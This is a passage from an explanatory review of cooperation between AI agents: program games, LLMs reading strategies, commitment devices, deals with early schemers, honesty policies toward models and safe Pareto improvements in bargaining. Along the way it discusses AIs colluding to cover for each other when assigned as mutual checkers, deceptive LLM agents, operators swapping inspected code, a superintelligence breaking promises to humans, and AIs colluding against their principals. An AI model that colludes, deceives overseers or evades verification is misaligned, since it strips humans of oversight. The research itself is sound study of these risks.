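| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The change at each threshold is abrupt. With behavioural signals and a caution of 0.8, every equilibrium at transparency 0.47 is mutual defection. At 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium appears, and every simulated population reaches it, although mutual defection is still an equilibrium. Below the thresholds, populations ended in mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges of low transparency where they kept cycling and both players cooperated about 20% of the time. At a caution of 1, programs cooperate only under full transparency, because any uncertainty leaves some probability that the other player is DefectBot.

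Programs that cooperate without checking their opponents can benefit from the checks that other programs make, provided that enough others make them. Under full transparency, all 1,000 simulated populations ended in full cooperation. DupocBot, which checks its opponent, survived in all of them, and CooperateBot, which always cooperates, survived in most. In every fully cooperative equilibrium, both players use DupocBot with a probability of at least one-ninth.

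The exact thresholds depend on these eight programs and on the rule for adding up probabilities. They also depend on the assumption that proofs of failed searches don't fit within the programs' limit. Whether they fit is an open question, and the answer determines what PrudentBot does. If they do fit, full cooperation still appears at high transparency, but at the higher caution levels it also appears in separate ranges of low transparency, so there is no single threshold.

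A high transparency level does not guarantee cooperation either. Suppose about a million programs (2²⁰) are arranged in pairs, and the two programs in each pair take opposite actions on every input. A signal that reveals the pair, but not which of its two programs is present, removes 19 of the 20 bits of uncertainty, so the transparency level is 0.95. But each player can switch to the other program in the pair without changing the signal, so the theorem on undetectable deviations applies and only mutual defection remains. A builder who wants others to trust an agent should therefore check whether the information others receive distinguishes the agent from ones that would act differently.

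Cooperation between agents is not always welcome. Duclaux and colleagues are mainly concerned with AI systems assigned to check one another, where cooperating would mean covering for each other. The people in charge of such systems would want to keep transparency between the agents below the threshold.

### Language models as readers of strategies

A program that receives another program's source code still has to interpret it. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which programs could read each other's source code, but the top three finishers didn't use it and played at random. Language models can now do some of this interpretation.

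*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* tests how well language models can predict a program's behaviour from its code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner gave models the Python code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an unconditional cooperator. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88.0% of the time with comments and strategy names removed, and 84.2% of the time when every variable and function name was also replaced with a meaningless string, so it was mostly relying on the code's logic rather than the labels. Models did worse on strategies that use randomness. Current models probably read code better than these 2025 ones, but a driver with 88% accuracy would still refuse to stop when only 10% of travellers pay.

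In a second experiment, agents based on the open-weight model Kimi-K2 wrote programs that played each other. Each match had ten stages. At each stage, both agents saw the other's previous program and wrote a new one, and the two new programs then played ten rounds. Some agents were told only to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped. The deceptive agents tried most often to exploit their opponents but did not substantially outscore them.

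Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then simulated populations of the three types. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of honest agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones. In a game about collecting coins on a grid, the plain payoff maximisers took over. Readable code therefore did not reliably lead to cooperation. It also cannot fully explain the cooperation that did arise, because the programs read their opponents' code most in the first stage and later relied more on the history of play, which is all that tit for tat needs.

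Glass replaces code with strategies that players write in plain language. One player, the dictator, holds 60 units and either shares them equally or takes them all. A language model judge reads both players' documents and works out what the dictator's strategy implies. Every strategy takes a turn as dictator against every other and against itself. Payoffs grow with the logarithm of the amount received, so a player gains about five times as much from receiving a share as the dictator loses by giving one. A player therefore loses much more when others misread a cooperative strategy as selfish than by sharing once too often.

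Six of the nine strategies, including "always share" and "always take", were weakly dominated, meaning that another strategy did at least as well against all nine and better against at least one. The highest scorer shares if and only if the other player would share with it. Against a copy of itself, both sharing and taking are consistent with its text. Löb's theorem resolves this ambiguity for two FairBots, but here the judge resolved it by choosing to share. Two other judge models agreed with the first on 97.5% and 96.3% of the 81 decisions, so the results depend little on which of these models is the judge. A judge that resolved the ambiguity the other way could still make two strategies written to cooperate take from each other.

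### Readable programs and unreadable models

In both of these studies, others read a short program or document, while the language model that wrote or judged it remains as opaque as before. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, explain why one neural network cannot simply take another's weights as input. A network may have billions of weights, and a network that reads them would have to be larger still. If two networks must read each other, each would have to be larger than the other. The weights are also a poor description of behaviour. Reordering the units inside a layer, along with their connections, changes the list of weights but not what the network does. A CliqueBot that compared weights would therefore defect against a network that differed from its own only in the order of its units.

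Lin and colleagues have a language model write each agent's strategy as code. The model reads the other agent's current program, writes a program in response and revises it after seeing test results and scores. Then the agents swap roles. With o4-mini, this quickly found the best joint outcome in three simple coordination games. In a grid world where two agents must collect food together, performance was unstable and fell in later steps. In all four tasks the agents wanted the same outcome, so neither had any reason to show false code. Lin and colleagues give this as part of their justification for sharing code in full.

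A developer can use this approach without making the language model transparent. If the model writes a short program and the program alone takes the action, the other side only has to understand the program. This works for decisions that fit into a short program, such as whether to release a payment. If the model can still decide case by case, the other side has to judge the model, and a readable statement of its strategy is only a promise.

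### Making sure that the inspected code is what runs

Even a perfectly readable program offers no assurance if its owner can replace it after the inspection. The other side cannot detect the replacement, so the Prisoner's Dilemma returns to mutual defection. The program game rules out such a replacement by definition. Glass notes that his game does too, because the judge derives every decision from the published document, so the author cannot depart from it unobserved. The operator of an ordinary AI agent has many chances to do so, since they can change the agent's instructions, its weights or the program it has shown to others.

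Something outside the agent therefore has to tie the inspected code to the later action. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) examines ways to do this without a single trusted party. One is a smart contract, a program that a network of computers stores and runs on a shared ledger. Its author cannot change or stop it alone unless it allows this. A traveller with a phone could lock $1,000 in a contract that pays the driver on arrival. The driver would then only need to read the contract, and could safely pick up even the 90% of travellers who would otherwise not pay.

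A large model is too expensive to run inside such a contract. Its operator can instead run it elsewhere and provide a cryptographic proof that a particular output came from the model the operator committed to, without revealing the weights. According to Sun and colleagues, this was possible in 2023 for networks the size of GPT-2, which is small by today's standards, and added 10 to 20 times the normal running time. The proof establishes which model acted, but the other side still has to find out by other means how that model behaves.

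Watching for defection and punishing it afterwards was cheaper and, in 2023, more common. If the traveller leaves a deposit and monitoring catches 80% of those who don't pay, the deposit must exceed $1,250 for paying the $1,000 fare to be the better choice. Sun and colleagues warn that penalties fail when cheating occasionally brings an enormous gain, and mention losses of $20 million from exploits of this kind.

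These devices depend on input from people and programs. The traveller's contract pays out only if it receives a report that the traveller has arrived, and either side may gain from a false report. The device's operator can also abuse its position. On a blockchain, the party that decides the order of transactions can see other agents' commitments before they take effect, simulate the outcome and insert its own transactions just before or after them. Agents that want to keep their weights private may ask a mediator to vouch for them, but the mediator can take bribes to misreport, and no single agent can prove that it did.

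An agreement can be reliably enforced and still be unfair. Sun and colleagues cite earlier work in which one learning agent learned to propose contracts that gave it almost all the gains from cooperation and left the others barely better off than with no contract.

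## Deciding what to promise and how to bargain

A contract can hold $1,000 for a driver, but most of what people want from an AI, such as honest work over several years, can't be deposited in advance. If nothing outside the agent can enforce a promise, the builder has to decide what inside the agent will make it keep that promise.

### Three ways to build an agent that pays

The builder can take the later decision away from the agent by having a short program release the payment on arrival, whatever the agent thinks by then. Others can easily check such a program, but it covers only what its author foresaw. It would also pay a driver who robbed the traveller on the way, and it may leave the agent free to steal the $1,000 back afterwards. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* raises a related worry that an AI may secretly change something in its surroundings before rebuilding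 itself so that others can read it. Ruling this out would take a lot of effort.

An agent that values keeping its word needs no such rule. In town it pays because it would rather be $1,000 poorer than break a promise, and it can work out what the promise meant in cases nobody wrote down. Training an AI to have that value is difficult because the AI may learn something that matches promise-keeping in every training case but differs elsewhere. Yudkowsky and Soares, in *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, compare this to evolution, which selected humans for reproduction and gave them a taste for ice cream. Even if an agent does learn to keep every promise, kidnappers can profit by extracting one at gunpoint.

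An agent can also follow functional decision theory and choose the policy it would want others to have predicted. It pays the driver but refuses to pay a kidnapper, because a policy of paying ransoms attracts kidnappers. But if it concludes in town that the driver would have stopped for anyone, it keeps the money, and it may reach that conclusion too readily. People who cannot see how such an agent reasons should not rely on its promises.

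### Whether an AI would keep a promise to humans

Yudkowsky and Soares expect humanity to be in this position with a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. They imagine a young AI that humans could still shut down. It promises that if they let it grow into a superintelligence, it will devote a significant share of the universe's resources to a future they would consider wonderful. Once it has grown, nobody can punish it for breaking the promise, and Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that it would value promises for their own sake.

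Even if the young AI could bind its later self, humans could not distinguish it from an AI that was lying or mistaken about itself. It might offer them tools for analysing its mind, but they could not tell whether the tools worked. Yudkowsky and Soares compare humans to someone buying a used car for $8,000. If a working car is worth $10,000 to the buyer and a broken one is worth nothing, the buyer should want more than an 80% chance that the car works. An ordinary buyer may face worse odds than a mechanic, because a clever salesman can sell working cars to mechanics and broken ones to everybody else.

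In the same way, they expect an AI to keep deals only with parties that can tell whether it will keep them. Two superintelligences could read each other well enough to hold each other to their promises, much as two FairBots do with proofs. A superintelligence looking back at humans would conclude that they would have released any AI that agreed to the deal, so its release did not depend on whether it would keep its promise.

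The opposing argument begins with an AI of roughly human ability that never lies, even to itself, and can change itself so that it will do a particular thing. Humans ask it to protect them from more dangerous AIs in exchange for half of the universe's resources. Because it never lies, its yes or no must be truthful. If it prefers the deal to no deal, it commits itself and then says yes. At that moment, how well the humans can read it makes no difference.

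Humans must first find such an AI. They could read what AIs write to each other about cases like the hitchhiker's when the AIs don't know that humans are reading. AIs that plan together have a reason to be honest in these discussions, because lying about their policies would spoil the planning. An AI might also want to be able to say truthfully that it keeps its word even to those who cannot inspect it, since this would bring it more offers.

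Critics doubt that an agent's honesty now implies that it will keep its promise much later. An agent gains more by being honest only with those who can check, so it may be honest among its equals and still deceive humans. It is also unclear whether an agent of human ability can bind a far more intelligent successor, even if it promises sincerely. Yudkowsky and Soares point out, with some caution about the analogy, that most adults don't feel bound by what they promised at age four. The successor might even be right to break the promise, for example if it finds the other side's aims abhorrent. A defender can answer that committing may be more like taking up a vocation, which changes what the agent cares about, than like making a calculation. Critics doubt that a more competent agent would change itself so deeply for strangers.

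The two sides disagree about whether an AI that is honest at human-level ability would stay honest after becoming far more capable, when it could break its promise without penalty. They also disagree about whether humans need only recognise a general trait in a mind close to their own level, as the optimistic view holds, or must predict the decisions of the superintelligence that the AI will become, as Yudkowsky and Soares hold.

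Recognising honesty is the easier task, but it still needs a very accurate test. If one AI in 1,000 is honest in the required sense, a test that passes every honest AI and 1% of the others will pass about ten of the others for each honest one. AIs that learn about the search also have a reason to fake honesty.

### When humans promise to pay an AI

Yudkowsky and Soares grant that weaker AIs may keep deals, and several proposals concern AIs that are too weak to take over. The AI would help first, by working safely or by helping to stop more dangerous AIs, and humans would pay it later. This puts humans in the traveller's position, and the AI has to judge whether they will pay.

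Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* points out that humans have to offer more generous terms to make up for the AI's doubts that they will pay. If helping costs the AI the equivalent of $1,000 and it sees a 25% chance that humans will pay, humans must promise more than $4,000. Some promises may not be credible however generous they are. LawAI, a legal think tank, argues that humans cannot credibly promise to honour rights that protect an AI's wellbeing, especially as AI becomes more capable.

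An AI is not a legal person, so it cannot sue a company that breaks a promise to it. In *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs*, Nardo (2025) suggests that the company sign separate contracts with several people whom the AI trusts. Each person publicly recommends that AIs work for the company, and the company owes each of them a payment if the AI has behaved safely and usefully and would spend the money acceptably. Each person also promises the AI that they will spend the payment as it asks. Courts would not enforce that promise, but they already enforce contracts between companies and people. The AI therefore has to trust a few individuals, whom it can choose from different countries, rather than the company.

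In the discussion below the proposal, Nardo wrote that the credibility would come mostly from particular people's habit of keeping promises, rather than from legal or cryptographic mechanisms. Redwood Research had proposed a foundation whose trustees would represent the AIs, which would also give an AI someone other than the company to trust.

Mikhail Samin objected that the AI cannot check whether the contracts exist, because the company may have faked everything the AI sees. Nardo had no solution for AIs under tight control. An AI that moves freely around the internet would be harder to deceive this way, but also harder to monitor. Stephen Fowler worried that the approach makes blackmail more credible and gives a manipulative AI leverage over prominent people. Nardo would not give AIs control of large resources until humanity is much more secure, but would make small payments earlier, such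 as a $100 donation to a charity the AI chooses, to set a precedent.

Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) deals with faked offers. Developers routinely lie to their models in tests, so a model that receives a generous offer can reasonably suspect another test. Under the draft policy, a company reserves a pair of text markers and promises not to deceive its models in anything it writes between them. The company filters the markers out of what users type, lets only designated staff use them, logs each use and reports publicly every quarter.

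The draft makes two exceptions. Training data may contain false statements between the markers, so that the model can learn what people really say about the policy. The company may also test a model on such statements if the model has to withstand any input and the company cannot filter them out, but it must first train that model not to trust them.

Researchers also need to study models that don't know about the policy, or even that they are AIs. The company promises not to deceive these models with false offers of cooperation, with a similar exception for models that must withstand any input. This rules out some useful experiments, but without the promise, a model that received a real offer could suspect it was false. The company would also keep the weights of deployed models so that it could compensate them later.

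A dishonest company could announce all of this and fake the evidence. Forethought hopes that advanced models will be able to distinguish real public discussion of the policy from fake discussion. A long record of kept promises would be harder to fake than a policy document. Yudkowsky and Soares, despite their doubts about superintelligence, also want people to keep their word to AIs. They object to promising ChatGPT $2,000 without meaning to pay, a promise that sometimes got users more thorough answers in 2024.

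### Credible threats and clashing demands

Carrying out a threat, like paying the driver, often brings no benefit when the time comes. A victim who expects the threatener to back down can ignore the threat, but one who can read the threatener's program and see that it will carry out the threat may do better to give in. Readable commitments therefore help blackmailers as well as honest travellers, and they can hold a partner to a lopsided agreement like the one in which player 2 cooperates only 40% of the time.

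Commitments can also produce conflicts that nobody wants. Suppose two AIs have to divide 10 units, and each either demands 7 or accepts what the other leaves. If one demands 7 and the other accepts, they get 7 and 3. If both accept, they get 5 each. If both demand 7, they fight. Each has an even chance of winning all 10 units but loses 5 by fighting, so each ends up with 0 on average.

If an AI thinks that the other will accept with probability q, demanding is worth 7q to it, and accepting is worth

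5q + 3(1 − q) = 3 + 2q.

Demanding is better if q is above 60%. If both AIs are that confident, both lock in their demand and they fight.

Being able to read each other does not prevent this if each AI locks in its demand before checking the other's. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing conflict between AIs, describes a case in which each demands 60%. Each AI could promise to withdraw its demand if the two clash, but the other could exploit that promise by demanding more, so both may prefer to keep their demands fixed.

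*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) shows that the problem also arises in program games. Two AI assistants are arranging a meeting between their owners. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first owner and 1 to the second, and slot 2 is worth 1 to the first and 3 to the second. Slot 3 is worth 1 to each, and not meeting is worth 0. If each owner expects the other's program to give way to an unconditional demand, the first submits "always slot 1", the second submits "always slot 2", and they don't meet.

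### Making conflict cheaper without changing the demands

The two AIs that divide 10 units could both add a fallback to their programs:

```
choose a demand as if a clash would lead to a fight
if the demands are compatible: carry them out
if they clash and the other program has this fallback: hold a lottery
otherwise: fight
```

The lottery gives all 10 units to one AI, with the same odds as the fight. If running it uses up 1 unit from each AI, each gets 4 on average after a clash instead of 0. Both still demand 7, and nothing changes when the demands are compatible. This is a safe Pareto improvement, a change in how agents bargain that leaves no party worse off, whatever would have happened otherwise. The AIs don't have to agree on a fair division or on who would have given way.

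The first line of the fallback is essential. If an AI took the lottery into account when choosing its demand, demanding 7 would be worth 7q + 4(1 − q), or 4 + 3q. For any q, this is more than the 3 + 2q from accepting. Both AIs would then always demand 7 and get 4 each, even when they would otherwise both have accepted and got 5. So each AI needs assurance that the other has not raised its demand because of the fallback. To get that assurance from the other's program, it has to verify what the program would have done without a fallback.

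Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, avoid this problem by improving every outcome together. Their example is a version of Chicken, a game in which two drivers head towards each other and each can dare or swerve. Before playing, the players agree to choose between two tokens that stand for these moves, and commit to actions and payments that depend on the tokens chosen.

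| | Original payoffs | Payoffs with tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Player 1 dares, player 2 swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Player 1 swerves, player 2 dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the players rank every choice and gamble exactly as before. They should therefore play the token game as they would have played the original. The extra value comes from a third move by player 2, which gives player 1 a payoff of 8 and player 2 nothing. Player 2 would never choose this move without an agreement, but can commit to it in return for a payment. If player 1 dares and player 2 swerves in the token game, player 2 makes this move and player 1 hands over 3 of the 8, leaving player 1 with 5 and player 2 with 3.

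The AIs dividing 10 units have no such reserve, because every peaceful outcome uses all 10. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that an outside party can help in nearly all such games by buying a contract whose payout depends on the token outcome.

Threats allow another kind of safe Pareto improvement. Suppose Alice threatens to destroy something valuable unless an AI pays her. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) considers giving the AI a surrogate goal, which makes it care just as much about preventing some other, harmless act. Alice can then threaten the harmless act instead and get paid as often as before, so she is no worse off, as she would be if the AI committed never to give in. If she carries out her threat, nothing of real value is lost. This works only if she believes that the AI will respond to both threats alike.

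The parties still have to settle on the same improvement. If one AI proposes an even lottery and the other a lottery with 60–40 odds, they face the bargaining problem again. DiGiovanni and colleagues offer a partial solution, proving that if nobody expects others to punish a willingness to renegotiate, each player does at least as well by accepting any improvement up to a certain floor. The floor is the player's lowest payoff in any efficient outcome, meaning one where no player can do better without another doing worse. In the meeting example it is 1 for each owner, so both programs should be willing to fall back on slot 3. In the division of 10 units, an efficient outcome could give one AI everything, so the floor is 0, which is no better than the fight.

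AIs may also lose the option before they need it. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of a developer who forbids an AI to change its values without human approval. This sensible precaution would prevent the AI from adopting a surrogate goal if no human was left to approve it. A safe Pareto improvement also protects only the parties to the bargain, and two AIs that cooperate may be colluding against the people they serve.

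### Different standards and private information

Agents designed to cooperate can still fail to do so if their tests are incompatible. Simulation-based and proof-based programs usually cooperate with each other, but Oesterheld found an exception in a PrudentBot whose standard is slightly too strict. If ε is 0.01, his simulating program defects against an unconditional defector 99% of the time. A PrudentBot that requires proof that this rate is at least 99% cooperates with the simulating program, and both get a payoff of 2. A PrudentBot that requires 99.5% defects, and neither program averages more than 0.03. Developers who want their agents to cooperate should therefore compare such thresholds in advance.

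Readable strategies also don't reveal everything that matters in a negotiation. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives the example of two countries on the verge of war over a territory. Country 1 proposes a division but doesn't know whether country 2's army is strong or weak. Suppose the territory is worth 100, war costs each side 10, and country 2 has a 70% chance of winning if strong and a 30% chance if weak. A strong country 2 expects 60 from war and a weak one expects 20.

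If country 1 thinks its opponent is equally likely to be weak or strong, it can offer 60 and keep 40 for certain. Or it can offer 20, which a weak opponent accepts and a strong one answers with war. Country 1 then gets 80 if the opponent is weak and 20 if it is strong. That averages 50, which is more than 40, so it makes the low offer and risks the war.

Country 2 could let inspectors confirm its strength, but they would also discover a weak point that country 1 could attack. Country 1 would then offer only 60, no more than country 2 expects from war, so country 2 refuses the inspection.

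DiGiovanni and Clifton solve this with programs that disclose private information only to programs committed to using it as agreed. For example, country 2's program could reveal everything to a program that is certain to leave the weak point alone and to give 65 to country 2 if it is strong and 25 if it is weak. Country 2 then gains 5 in either case, and country 1 averages 55 instead of 50. In general, such programs can sustain any efficient outcome that gives each side at least as much as it could get if the others punished it while keeping their own information secret.

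This is hard to do in practice because an agent's code may contain the secrets it wants to protect. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping the strategy and the private information in separate modules and showing only the strategy. Alternatively, the agents could put copies of themselves into a sealed environment, where the copies inspect each other in full and report only what each agent's program allows. If a copy tries to send out anything more, the environment deletes everything inside it.
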